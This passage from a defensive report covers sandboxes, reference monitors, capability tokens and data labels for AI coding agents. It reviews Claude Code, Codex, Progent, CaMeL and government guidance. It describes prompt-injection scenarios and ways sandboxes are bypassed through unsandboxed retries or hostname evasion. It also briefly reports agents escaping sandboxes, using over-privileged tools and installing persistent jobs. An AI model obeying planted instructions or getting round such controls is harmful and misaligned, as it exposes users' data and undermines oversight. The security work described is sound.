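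On Linux, coding agents combine several sandboxing tools. Bubblewrap starts a process with a restricted view of the computer, in which some folders may be read-only and others missing. Seccomp, a Linux kernel feature, filters system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the kernel, and can refuse whole categories of them. The filter can't read the file name in a request, so the sandbox still needs separate file rules. Landlock, another kernel feature, lets a program without administrator rights restrict file access for itself and any process it starts. OpenAI's Codex normally uses bubblewrap and seccomp, with Landlock as a fallback for compatibility.

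Claude Code's optional seccomp filter blocks Unix domain sockets, which programs on the same computer use to communicate. Through these sockets, a program outside the sandbox might receive a request from inside it and carry it out with its own greater privileges, a problem known as the confused deputy. Anthropic warns that giving sandboxed commands access to certain sockets effectively gives them access to the whole computer.

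Network limits usually need a proxy, a program that makes connections for other programs. Claude Code runs its proxy outside the sandbox. On Linux, a sandboxed command has no direct connection to the network, and on macOS, Seatbelt blocks nearly every connection except the one to the proxy. The proxy checks the requested hostname against a list and either makes the connection or refuses it. A program that can't use the proxy gets no connection.

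The limits also have to cover every process that a command starts. If they applied only to Python, a Python script could start a file-copying utility to copy files that Python couldn't. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* says the restrictions cover any scripts or programs a command starts. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says Codex's restrictions cover the Git commands, package managers and test runners it uses.

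### Sandboxes on Windows

Codex had no sandbox on Windows when David Wiesen joined its engineering team in September 2025. Users had to approve nearly every command or let the agent run without restrictions. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains why Windows' existing tools didn't solve the problem.

AppContainer, Windows' native sandbox, suits applications whose exact needs are known in advance, but a coding agent may use almost any developer tool. Windows Sandbox provides a disposable virtual machine, but Codex needs to work on the developer's real files with the developer's own tools, and the Home edition of Windows doesn't include it. Wiesen also considered Windows' integrity levels, which stop less trusted processes from changing more trusted files. To let Codex write to a project this way, he would have had to mark the whole folder as low-trust,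 which would have let every other low-trust process write there too.

Wiesen's first prototype created an artificial identity for the sandbox and gave it permission to write only to chosen folders. Windows allowed a write only if both the user and this identity had permission, which is the *A* ∩ *S* rule applied to writing. This worked well for files and didn't require administrator rights. But the prototype restricted network access only through settings that programs could ignore, which he judged too weak to withstand hostile code.

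Windows Firewall could enforce a network block, but its rules couldn't target processes by the sandbox's artificial identity. A rule for Python would have affected every use of Python on the computer, including the developer's own. OpenAI therefore had to run sandboxed commands under separate user accounts. Codex now creates two accounts, and the firewall blocks one of them from the network. Setting them up requires administrator rights, and the installer has to let the new accounts read folders that Windows normally keeps private to the developer.

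Microsoft has since begun building sandboxing for agents into Windows. Its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers in June 2026. An agent's developer writes a policy, and Windows enforces it using one of several kinds of isolation. Process isolation is the lightest and suits coding agents, which start many short commands. GitHub's command-line Copilot agent already uses it. Session isolation gives an agent its own Windows account and separates it from the user's desktop, clipboard and keyboard. It suits longer jobs that run alongside the user's work.

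### Virtual machines

The sandboxes described so far share a kernel with the user's other programs, so a flaw in that kernel could let a process escape. Sandboxes have failed in practice. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta* reports multiple cases of agents escaping them, and OpenAI published a report in August 2026 on its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face.

A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. A program called a hypervisor isolates it from the host computer, with help from the processor. A process that takes control of the virtual machine's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the user's files.

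This separation also makes the work less convenient, because the virtual machine needs its own copies of the developer's tools and a way to exchange files with her computer. Microsoft plans to add micro-VMs, small virtual machines with less overhead than full ones, and recommends them for agents that process sensitive data or run untrusted code. A process sandbox may be a reasonable choice for someone using an agent to tidy her own project, but the case for a virtual machine is stronger when the agent tests programs sent in by strangers.

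### The reporting agent with three permissions

The reporting agent from the earlier example had an account with 11 permissions but needed only three for its weekly report. Nobody else uses the account, so the simplest remedy is for the administrator to remove the other eight. If other jobs came to depend on those permissions, she could instead run the agent's Python process in a sandbox that only allows it to read the sales folder, write to the reports folder and contact the mail server.

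OpenAI's permission profiles, a beta feature of Codex, can express such a policy. The administrator denies access to the whole disk and then allows the two folders and the host. She also has to let Python read its own program files and libraries, or it won't start. In a Codex profile, write access to a folder includes read access, so the agent can also read old reports.

On Linux, the agent reads January's sales as follows.

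1. Python asks the kernel to open the file for reading.
2. The kernel finds that the account has permission, because the sales folder is one of the five it can read.
3. The kernel finds that the sandbox also allows the file to be read.
4. Python receives the data and adds up the month's sales.

Suppose a planted sentence in one of the sales files leads the agent to try to include salaries in the report. Python tries to open a payroll file. The account can read that folder too, so the check in step 2 succeeds, but the sandbox's rules don't allow it and Python gets an error. If the agent then tries the file-copying utility, that fails too because it inherits the same limits, so the administrator doesn't have to block either program by name.

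| | Python outside the sandbox | Python inside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Read the sales folder | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write to the reports folder | Allowed | Allowed |
| Contact the mail server | Allowed | Allowed |
| Use the eight surplus permissions | Allowed | Refused |

The agent may have trouble emailing the report, because Python's standard mail library opens its own connection and doesn't use a web proxy. In a sandbox like Claude Code's, that connection would fail even if the mail server were on the allowlist. The administrator could have the agent send the report through the mail service's web interface, which works through the proxy.

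A sandbox is even more useful for the analyst who wanted a chart. She has to keep access to her own email, but she can run her agent's commands without that access because the agent doesn't need it.

### What Claude Code and Codex allow by default

Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen different defaults. The table covers commands that run inside the sandbox. It is based on Anthropic's documentation from October 2026, OpenAI's from June to September 2026, and Wiesen's account.

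| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first use | Off | On |
| Native Windows | No sandbox | Sandbox available |
| Files that commands can read | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| Folders that commands can write to | The project, a temporary folder and folders the user has added | The workspace and temporary folders |
| Network access at first | No approved hosts | Off |
| If the sandbox can't enforce its limits | Runs commands without it | Refuses commands whose selected profile it can't enforce |

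Codex's default matters because many people never change their settings. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, still recommended in September 2026 that users start most tasks in the mode that asks before Codex uses the internet or leaves the workspace. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code have to turn its sandbox on themselves. On Windows, they also have to run it inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux on Windows, because Claude Code has no sandbox for Windows itself.

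Codex and Claude Code both keep some files read-only inside folders where commands can otherwise write. These include the agents' own settings, because a command that could edit them might give later commands more access. Codex also protects the folder where Git keeps a project's history, so its default limits block commands from committing changes. Claude Code protects only certain files in that folder.

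By default, neither sandbox does much to stop the commands inside it from reading files. Anthropic notes that commands can read files containing passwords unless the user lists those files as protected. The network limit therefore has to stop secrets from leaving the computer.

If an agent in Claude Code's sandbox had installed one of the malicious Nx releases, the malware would have inherited the sandbox's limits. It could still have read the developer's credentials, but it could have posted them to GitHub only if the sandbox allowed access to that host, which the developer might already have approved for other work. The sandbox would not have applied if she had installed Nx herself from an ordinary terminal.

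Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's built-in tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages follow the permission rules instead. An administrator who wanted to keep a Claude-based reporting agent away from payroll would have to restrict its file tools too. MCP servers, which are programs that connect an agent to external services, also run outside the sandbox. When one boundary has to cover everything, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox program.

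OpenAI's permission profiles similarly cover commands but not app connections, MCP servers or tools that operate a browser, which have their own controls.

### When a task needs more access

Codex normally asks the user before it edits files outside the workspace or runs a command that needs the internet. If the user has chosen Auto-review, a second agent assesses the request instead. OpenAI notes that changing who reviews requests doesn't enlarge the sandbox.

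She can also turn network access on for all commands. They can then reach any destination unless she enables a separate proxy and gives it a list of hosts. An administrator who wanted the agent to use one package registry could therefore give it access to the whole internet with this one setting. For its own staff's agents, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

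In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user approves a new host when a command first tries to reach it, either for the current session or for future sessions too. In auto mode, Claude lists the hosts that a command needs, and the second-model judge reviews the list along with the command. If the judge approves, only that command can reach the hosts, and only while it runs. This is narrower than a lasting approval, which can leave a host available for months after a developer needed it once.

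If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. Anthropic allows this because some legitimate tools don't work in the sandbox, but the second attempt runs with the full permissions of the user's account. In Manual mode the user gets a prompt marked "unsandboxed", and in auto mode the judge reviews the command. If the user has switched off permission checks, the command runs without review.

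When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, an allow rule that matches the command also approves a retry outside the sandbox. Many users have such rules for interpreters like Python. If they turn the sandbox on and change nothing else, Claude can rerun a failed Python command outside it without asking them. They would do better to remove the rule or use strict mode, which disables unsandboxed retries.

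An organisation can turn the sandbox on for all its developers, disable these retries and make Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start. Central settings override developers' choices for on-or-off options. The organisation can also lock the list of approved hosts, but it can't lock the list of folders where commands may write, so developers can still add to it.

### Fewer permission prompts

Because the operating system limits what a sandboxed command can do, the harness can run it without the user's approval. Claude Code does this by default once users turn on the sandbox, but they can choose to keep the approval prompts. Some commands still need approval, including deletions of critical folders and anything covered by a specific ask rule.

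Anthropic added the sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025. TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure to businesses, reports that permission prompts fell by 84% in Anthropic's internal testing.

The percentage alone doesn't show how many sessions Anthropic compared or what kind of work they involved. A developer who edits files within one project would probably avoid more prompts than one whose work depends on many outside services. Anthropic's employees may also have set up their computers with unusual care. The test measured interruptions, and having fewer of them doesn't show that the agent caused less harm.

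Even so, users may stay more alert if the sandbox keeps most sessions to a handful of prompts. Anthropic's paid testers refused dangerous commands less often as requests accumulated, but they weren't comparing sessions with and without a sandbox, so this benefit is a guess. Most testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so the larger benefit probably comes from limiting the commands that nobody reviews.

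### Costs in set-up and compatibility

Claude Code's sandbox needs no extra software on a Mac. On Linux, the user has to install bubblewrap and a program that passes network traffic to the proxy. Recent versions of Ubuntu restrict a kernel feature that bubblewrap depends on, so an administrator may also have to change a security policy. Codex has the same problem on these systems. Both sandboxes may fail to work properly inside a tightly restricted container, a common setup for automated testing.

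Some tools fail even when the sandbox starts correctly. Anthropic lists Docker, which builds and runs containers, as incompatible. Most database drivers can't connect because they don't use the proxy. In Claude Code's sandbox, Git can contact a server over SSH (a common method of secure login) on Linux once the user has allowed the host, but not on a Mac.

Developers can exclude a troublesome tool from Claude Code's sandbox, but the tool then runs with the user's full permissions. Excluding an interpreter would defeat most of the sandbox's purpose, because Claude could write any program and run it outside the sandbox. If a tool only needs access to one more folder or host, Anthropic recommends allowing that access in the sandbox's rules instead.

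This isn't possible for Docker. A team that uses Docker for every test can exclude the specific Docker commands it needs from the sandbox and have somebody approve each use, which brings back some of the prompts. It could also move the whole agent into a virtual machine with its own copy of Docker. This takes longer to prepare, but Docker then can't control the developer's computer.

With Codex's Windows sandbox, changing permissions across a large project can be slow. Wiesen found that revising the sandbox's rules later is also harder than on a Mac, where Codex can generate a new profile. OpenAI offers a version that needs no administrator rights, but its network isolation is weaker.

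### Misuse within the limits

A sandboxed reporting agent can still mail the sales data to the wrong person, as it could with the narrowed account. The kernel has no information about who should receive the report and can't check whether the totals are correct.

McKerchar, writing for Sophos, discusses what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. If an agent has all three, an attacker who can plant instructions in the content may be able to make it send him the data. A sandbox can remove one of the three. Codex's offline default, for example, blocks commands from communicating with the outside world. But if the sales files contain comments typed by customers, the reporting agent needs all three to do its job.

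Lists of approved hosts help less when a host serves many customers. GitHub, for example, holds strangers' accounts as well as the developer's own project, and Anthropic warns that allowing such a broad domain can let data leak. By default, Anthropic's proxy checks the hostname a program requests but doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't check what the program sends. Anthropic acknowledges that the hostname check can be evaded. A company could inspect the traffic with its own proxy, but it would have to decrypt the traffic and still decide which uploads are legitimate.

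Files written inside a sandbox can also cause harm later, when they are used outside it. For example, a coding agent may write a faulty build script that does no harm while the sandbox limits it. If the developer later runs the script herself, it has all her permissions. For this reason, OpenAI advises users to treat changes to scripts, build steps and shared folders as sensitive. The developer can reduce the risk by reading the changes first or by running new code in a sandbox too.

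### Separate accounts and credential brokers

Part of this remaining risk depends on the agent's accounts and credentials. For example, the reporting agent could use a mail account that the mail server allows to send only to company addresses. A planted instruction to send the figures to an outsider would then fail even though the sandbox allows the connection, but the agent could still send them to the wrong colleague.

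Separate accounts also help investigators distinguish an agent's actions from its user's, which was a problem for analysts in Sophos's cases because both appeared in the logs under one name. Microsoft's session isolation attributes everything the agent does to the agent's own identity. Investigators still need the session record to find out why the agent took those actions.

Credentials need more protection, because somebody who steals one may be able to use it from another computer long after the agent has stopped. A credential broker is a program outside the sandbox that holds the real credential and uses it on the agent's behalf. Claude Code offers a form of this that Anthropic calls masking, which can be used, for example, for an access token stored in an environment variable.

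1. The harness gives the sandboxed command a meaningless placeholder instead of the token.
2. The command puts the placeholder in a request to an approved service.
3. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request on.

If the command writes the placeholder to a log or sends it to a different service, nobody can use it to log in. The user has to specify which credentials to mask, because Claude Code has no built-in list. The proxy has to decrypt requests to replace the placeholder, which requires an experimental setting. On a Mac, Claude Code can mask environment variables but not files. If the user sets a file to be masked, Claude Code blocks access to it instead, so a program that logs in with that file stops working in the sandbox.

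Masking hides the token, but the agent can still use it for anything the service allows, including deleting a project if the token has that permission. The same limit would have applied at Binance, where the attackers took over an engineer's computer that held a deployment token. A broker could have kept them from copying the token, but they might still have asked the broker to deploy their container from the engineer's computer.

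McKerchar therefore recommends a stricter method, which he calls sealed tools, for the most sensitive services. The broker writes the whole request from a fixed template, and the agent can only choose the tool and fill in a few values. For the reporting agent, the administrator could provide a "send weekly report" tool with the recipients already set. The agent would then no longer need direct access to the mail server, and without that access it could not mail the figures to anyone else, though it could still put false figures in the report.

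Each sealed tool takes work to define, and the agent can't use a service until someone has wrapped it. McKerchar suggests starting with an organisation's three to five most sensitive connections. He found no project that provided the whole arrangement ready-made. The arrangement is much easier to apply to a weekly report than to the investigation of an unfamiliar fault, where the agent may need a different request at every step.

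### Disposable environments

An operator can also give the agent a temporary computer and delete it after the task. Codex's cloud service uses containers that OpenAI manages. A set-up process runs first, with network access and any secrets it needs to install software. OpenAI removes those secrets before the agent starts, so an instruction planted in the project's files can't make the agent reveal them. By default, the agent also works offline.

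Microsoft sells a similar service for Windows, called Windows 365 for Agents, in which the agent works on a computer in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft says that if someone compromises the agent, the damage stays within a disposable machine. Where an organisation can use such remote environments, McKerchar prefers them to local sandboxes because they separate the agent's files and processes more strongly and take less configuration.

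Deleting the environment also removes anything the agent set up to keep running. In the Mac case that Elastic described, the agent installed background jobs that would have survived a restart. Deleting a disposable machine would have removed them. An organisation gradually loses this benefit if it reuses the same machine for months instead of deleting it promptly.

Deleting the machine can't recall data that the agent has already sent or undo changes it has made to an outside database. The operator also has to copy the session's records elsewhere before deleting it, or investigators will lose them.

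## Checking each action against the task

A sandbox limits which files and hosts a process can reach, but it can't check whether the current task calls for sending a report or who should receive it. A reference monitor is a component outside the model that checks every access against a policy before the access happens. Its policy can take the task into account, so it can check both the need for the report and its recipient.

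### The reference monitor

*Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) gives the usual conditions for a reference monitor. It must be impossible to bypass, resistant to tampering, and small or orderly enough for people to evaluate. For an agent, the monitor can sit between the model and its tools, allowing or refusing each call the model proposes. This control would fail if the agent could edit the monitor's policy or reach the mail server without going through the monitor.

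In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder called for systems to refuse access by default, give each program only the privileges its job needs (least privilege), and check every access to every object (complete mediation).

In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) found that least privilege had become a staple of security practice, but that complete mediation had "failed to thrive". Agents often lack complete mediation too. According to *AgentCap* (2026), access policies commonly give an agent authority for a whole session instead of for a particular task or call.

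### Policies that name the task

An application control rule names a program, and a command rule matches a command's text. A monitor's policy can instead name the operation, the resource and the task. For the reporting agent's weekly report, the policy could have three rules:

| Operation | Resource | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Sales folder | Only this year's files |
| Write | Reports folder | Only new files |
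| Send | Mail service | Only to the sales managers |

The monitor blocks everything else. The rules don't refer to Python, and they expire when the report is finished. The third rule also stops the agent from mailing the figures to the wrong person, which the sandbox allowed.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege at several levels. A policy can limit which tools an agent sees, allow a tool call only when the current step needs it, and restrict what arguments the tool accepts, how much data it returns, and what authority a sub-agent receives. For example, a sales database could return monthly totals without customers' names.

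Agents don't reliably limit themselves to the privileges a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less privileged tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more privileged tool in over 30% of cases.

Policies like this work best with narrow tools. A "send mail" tool has a recipient field that the monitor can check. A tool that runs any Python program has only one important argument, the program's text, so the monitor would have to predict what the program will do. An operator can replace the general tool with narrow ones, like McKerchar's sealed tools, or have the operating system enforce the file and network rules while the program runs. Coding agents usually need operating-system enforcement.

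### Capability tokens

A monitor has to track each agent's permissions, especially when one agent delegates work to another. Some newer systems do this by issuing capabilities, Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy problem, as digital tokens.

Hegelich and colleagues use such tokens in ActiveSecHarness, their reference monitor for coding agents. A token lists the tools, folders, programs and hosts its holder may use, along with an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. It also includes a code that proves nobody has altered the list.

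1. The monitor creates a token and computes its code with a secret key.
2. To make a narrower token for a sub-agent, the system adds a restriction and computes a new code, using the old code as the key.
3. The sub-agent receives the restrictions and the new code, but not the old code.
4. When the sub-agent makes a call, the monitor repeats the calculation from its secret key and checks that the codes match.

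The sub-agent can't remove the restriction, because it would need the old code and can't work that out from the new one. The scope of a child token therefore always lies within its parent's:

Scope(child) ⊆ Scope(parent)

Suppose the reporting agent asks a sub-agent to draw the charts. The reporting agent can give it permission to read the sales folder and write to the reports folder, but not to use the mail service. A planted instruction in the sales data might still mislead the sub-agent, but the sub-agent couldn't mail anything.

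Other systems tie tokens more closely to the task. *AgentCap* describes short-lived tokens limited to an action, a resource, a session, a declared intent and a number of calls. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes CapScope, which uses trusted input to set an upper limit on capabilities for the whole task. CapScope then gives each agent its own capabilities and stores them outside the model's context, so planted text can't change them.

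A token can't correct a grant that was too broad at the start. If the administrator includes the payroll folder by mistake, the agent can pass that permission on to its sub-agents.

### Labels that follow data

A token specifies what an agent may do, but the danger of an action can depend on what the agent has already read. Connecting to a website is usually harmless, but it may be dangerous after the agent has read a file of passwords. A monitor can track what the agent has read by attaching labels to data.

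ActiveSecHarness gives each agent session and file a label with two parts. One part is a level of trust: trusted, sanitised, derived or untrusted. The other is either public or sensitive. When an agent reads a file, its session takes on the less trusted and more sensitive parts of the two labels. If *t* is the level of distrust, from 0 to 3, and *s* is 0 for public and 1 for sensitive, the combined label is:

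(max(*t*₁, *t*₂), max(*s*₁, *s*₂))

When the agent writes a file, the file takes on the session's label. Another agent that later reads the file takes on the label too, so copying a secret into a new file doesn't hide where it came from.

The monitor then uses the label to decide which actions to allow:

| What the agent has read | What the monitor does |
|---|---|
| Untrusted public text | Allows only the inspection of local files |
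| A summary derived from that text | Allows edits and offline tests, but no arbitrary commands or network access |
| Sensitive data | Blocks arbitrary commands and network access, however trusted the source |

Hegelich and colleagues keep a text's trust level separate from its sensitivity so that cleaning up the text doesn't release a secret. For example, removing hidden characters from a file can improve its trust level, but the file stays sensitive until the system removes the secret or a person approves its release.

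Labels can also block legitimate work. If the administrator marks the sales files as sensitive, the reporting agent can't send its report after reading them. Somebody has to approve the release each week, or the administrator has to write an exception for that report and its recipients.

### The ActiveSecHarness experiment

In a preprint from November 2026, Hegelich and colleagues tested their monitor on 252 prepared test cases, each describing one tool call. The set had 120 attacks, 120 benign software-engineering calls, and 12 more attack calls that represented single stages of longer intrusions. The researchers also tested a list of text patterns and a small language model acting as judge on the same calls.

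| Method | Attacks blocked, of 132 | Benign calls refused, of 120 | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 58 (43.9%) | 0 | 0.007 milliseconds |
| Small model as judge | 132 (100%) | 118 (98.3%) | 142 milliseconds |
| Monitor before tuning | 124 (93.9%) | 0 | 0.03 milliseconds |
| Monitor after tuning | 132 (100%) | 0 | 0.03 milliseconds |

The text patterns did worst on harmful files, catching only 18% of them, because a command's text often shows little about a file's contents. The judge allowed only two of the 252 calls, so it did barely better than a program that refuses every call.

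Before tuning, the monitor missed eight attacks. Three were harmless because the system would have treated their text as data, not commands. The monitor missed the other five because it lacked rules for certain files and one kind of credential. The researchers then wrote five new rules and retested the monitor on the same fixtures. It scored 100%, so the new rules worked on those cases, but the 93.9% score from before tuning is a better guide to how it would handle new ones.

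Even 93.9% is probably too favourable, because the researchers designed both the monitor and the fixtures using the same catalogue of attacks. They call the result out-of-sample because they had removed shortcuts based on the fixtures' tags and hadn't yet added the new rules. But attacks devised by someone else would be a harder test, since they might include types missing from the catalogue.

The comparison with the judge is weak evidence about language models in general, because the judge was very small by current standards, at 4 billion parameters, and received only a short instruction to answer "block" or "allow". Hegelich and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier model would block far fewer harmless calls. Claude Code's judge rarely blocked harmless calls in Anthropic's own test, although that test used different calls. The monitor's speed advantage is more likely to hold against other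 language models.

The monitor refused none of the 120 benign calls, but the 95% confidence interval for its true refusal rate extends to about 3%. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no refusals in 120 independent calls would be (1 − *p*)¹²⁰, which falls to 2.5% when *p* is about 3%. At a 3% refusal rate, about 95% of jobs with 100 benign calls would have at least one wrong refusal. The interval also assumes that the fixtures resemble real work, which nobody has tested.

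The researchers tested the monitor's decisions on these 252 calls using prepared descriptions, and no agent had to complete a job with them. The results therefore don't show how often an agent would recover after a refusal or how many jobs it would finish.

ActiveSecHarness may also be too large to evaluate easily. Besides its tokens and labels, it has separate checks for archives, malware, credentials, networks, processes and generated code. Each check addresses a real risk, but a mistake in any of them could leave a gap.

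### Attacks spread over several steps

Some attacks consist of steps that each look acceptable. Hegelich and colleagues tested such attacks separately, using 12 attack sequences and 12 benign ones, each with five steps. They compared their monitor with an idealised policy that fitted the task well but checked each action in isolation. They also tested a simple label that marked a session as tainted once the agent had read anything untrusted or sensitive.

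| Policy | Attack sequences stopped, of 12 | Benign sequences interrupted, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 8 | 0 |
| Simple tainted label | 12 | 10 |
| Two-part labels and file checks | 12 | 0 |

In one of the four attacks that the policy without memory missed, an agent read a secret and wrote it in altered form to a notes file. A second agent then read the notes and sent them to an approved host. The task allowed each action, but together they leaked the secret. The two-part labels stopped the attack because the notes file kept the label "sensitive" and the second agent inherited it.

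In another case, an agent read a planted instruction in a bug report and then tried to run a program that the task allowed. The monitor blocked the program because it had recorded that the agent had just read untrusted text.

The remaining two attacks hid harmful content inside files the agent was allowed to handle. A policy without memory could have caught these if it had inspected the files. The experiment therefore shows a clear need for memory in two of the 12 sequences and a need for better file inspection in the other two.

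The simple label shows why memory alone isn't enough. Ten of the 12 benign sequences began with outside material, such as a bug report or a crash log. The label then stopped the agent from editing code or running tests, which made it useless for most of the work.

The two-part labels avoided this partly because the agent could summarise a bug report and continue with the label "derived". But a summary can carry a planted instruction, so the more lenient label involves some risk. The monitor limits the damage by still blocking arbitrary commands and network access, but it can't detect whether the agent's code edits are good.

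With only 12 benign sequences, zero interruptions are compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%.

### Progent and CaMeL

Other researchers have tested two comparable systems, Progent and CaMeL, with agents that had to finish whole tasks. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor whose rules cover tool names and arguments. The monitor applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one, and refuses any call that no rule covers. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

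In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed.

1. The first policy allows the agent only to search for Alice's email.
2. The list says to summarise recent emails and post the summary on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model proposes rules for this, and because they widen the policy, they need approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model narrows the policy so that the agent can post only to that name, which needs no approval.
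4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent refuses the call.

The planted email might also fool the model that writes the policy. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare the old policy *P* with the proposed policy *P*′. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that a policy allows, Progent accepts the change automatically only if:

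*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Any other change needs approval. Depending on the settings, a person can review it, or Progent can accept or refuse all such changes automatically.

On AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office and banking tasks, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues report that the agent still completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent. Progent accepted every proposed change in this test to imitate a careless user, so this result doesn't depend on careful approval. When a security-conscious person reviewed the policies, no attacks succeeded.

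Before the agent reads any outside material, CaMeL has a model turn the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the tool calls. Because the program's steps are already set, text planted in the outside material can't add one. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), CaMeL complements a sandbox that permits email, because it can refuse a message based on where the data in the message came from.

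*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested both systems on harder tasks. All 60 of its tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way, compared with only 6 of AgentDojo's 97. Its tasks also include helpful third-party instructions, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. The table shows the results for two of the models and includes DRIFT, another system of the same general kind, for comparison.

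| | GPT-4o: tasks completed | GPT-4o: attacks that succeeded | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |

Task completion rates here were measured without an attack. CaMeL's perfect security record means little because the agent completed no tasks. CaMeL's fixed plan couldn't handle tasks whose next step depended on what the agent found. With Progent, the model had trouble choosing the right permissions from more than 30 tools. The model's mistakes accumulated until Progent was blocking almost every useful tool.

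Li and colleagues had an interest in the comparison, because some of them had also developed DRIFT. They apparently tested an earlier version of Progent. They also told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, so the results don't show how much human approval would have helped. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are old models by now, and a newer model might write better policies. But agents also completed many fewer tasks with DRIFT, which suggests that the difficulty isn't limited to its competitors.

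Another approach is to train the model itself to ignore planted instructions. Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, completed 55.0% of the tasks, but 9.0% of attacks succeeded. Shi and colleagues found that combining such a model with a monitor reduced successful attacks further on AgentDojo.

Producing a weekly report resembles AgentDojo's tasks because the steps are nearly the same each time. Diagnosing a slow server is closer to AgentDyn's tasks, and a strict policy is much more likely to block that work.

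### Who writes the policy

A monitor can perfectly enforce a bad policy. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between whether a policy expresses what the user meant to delegate and whether the system follows it. Tokens and solvers help only with enforcing the policy.

An administrator can write the policy by hand, which suits a job that stays the same. In *LivePI* (2026), researchers supplemented an agent's built-in protections with seven rules for risks such as payments and firewall changes. With these rules, no attack in their test succeeded, and the agent did its ordinary tasks almost as well as before. However, the researchers had also chosen the attacks, so they knew which risks to cover. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people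 make mistakes when writing rules by hand.

A model can write a policy for each request, which saves work and suits an agent with varied tasks. Shi and colleagues have the model write the first policy before it sees any outside material, so planted text can't influence it. This precaution doesn't help if the request is vague. "Sort out my inbox" might mean labelling messages or deleting them, and the model has to guess. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that a manipulated request may lead the system to grant more than the user intended.

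An organisation can combine the two methods. In Progent, the organisation's fixed rules take priority over the policy for the task. If the company with the reporting agent forbade all access to payroll, a model that misread a request could not grant that access.

### When the task changes

Suppose the sales managers read the weekly report and ask the agent why sales fell in March. The agent may now need access to the customer complaints, which the policy for the report didn't cover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* recommends that an agent's permissions change with the task, but that any wider access require explicit authorisation.

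*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to check tool access before each action and to set rate limits that reveal attempts to gain more privileges.

Somebody then has to decide whether to grant the request for more access. The sales managers can confirm that they asked the question, but they may not know what else is in the complaints folder. The administrator knows the folder but may not know why the agent needs it. A useful request would therefore include the task, the exact folder and how long the access will last.

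Too many such requests would bring back approval fatigue. On AgentDojo, only 6% of Progent's policy changes needed approval, but most of the benchmark's tasks were short and predictable. An investigation might need wider access at each step. The administrator could reduce interruptions by approving read access to a group of related folders at the start, while still requiring approval for any action that changes data or sends it out.

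Permissions also need to end when the task does. If the agent keeps its access to the complaints after answering the question, it will run next week's report with authority it doesn't need, and after a year of such questions it could regain most of the surplus permissions that the administrator removed. Issuing a new token for each task, with an expiry time, prevents this build-up without anyone having to remember to revoke access.

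## The joint government guidance of May 2026

Government agencies now also recommend checking an agent's authority before each action. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026 with CISA and NSA from the United States and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

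The document is advice and creates no legal duties. In its disclaimer, the agencies accept no liability for losses from relying on it. They wrote it for developers, vendors and operators of agents in government, critical infrastructure and industry.

Most broadly, the guidance recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It also suggests looking for lower-risk ways to handle repetitive work, such as simplifying or eliminating a process.

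The agencies don't define "low-risk", but they tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. By that test, drawing a chart from one spreadsheet is probably low-risk, but installing software on every company device isn't, because one bad update could stop everyone's work. Coding agents that run under a developer's own account are hard to fit within the advice because they inherit all the developer's access.

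Some government departments were already using agents widely. A month before the guidance appeared, Breaking Defense (2026) described tools that let Pentagon staff create their own agents without knowing how to program. Staff can also use agents that analyse financial data or official strategy documents. The NSA, which helped write the guidance, is part of the same department. Whether using such agents is consistent with the guidance depends on how sensitive the documents are and what else the agents can do.

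### Five categories of risk

ASD's ACSC and its partners sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with a hypothetical scenario.
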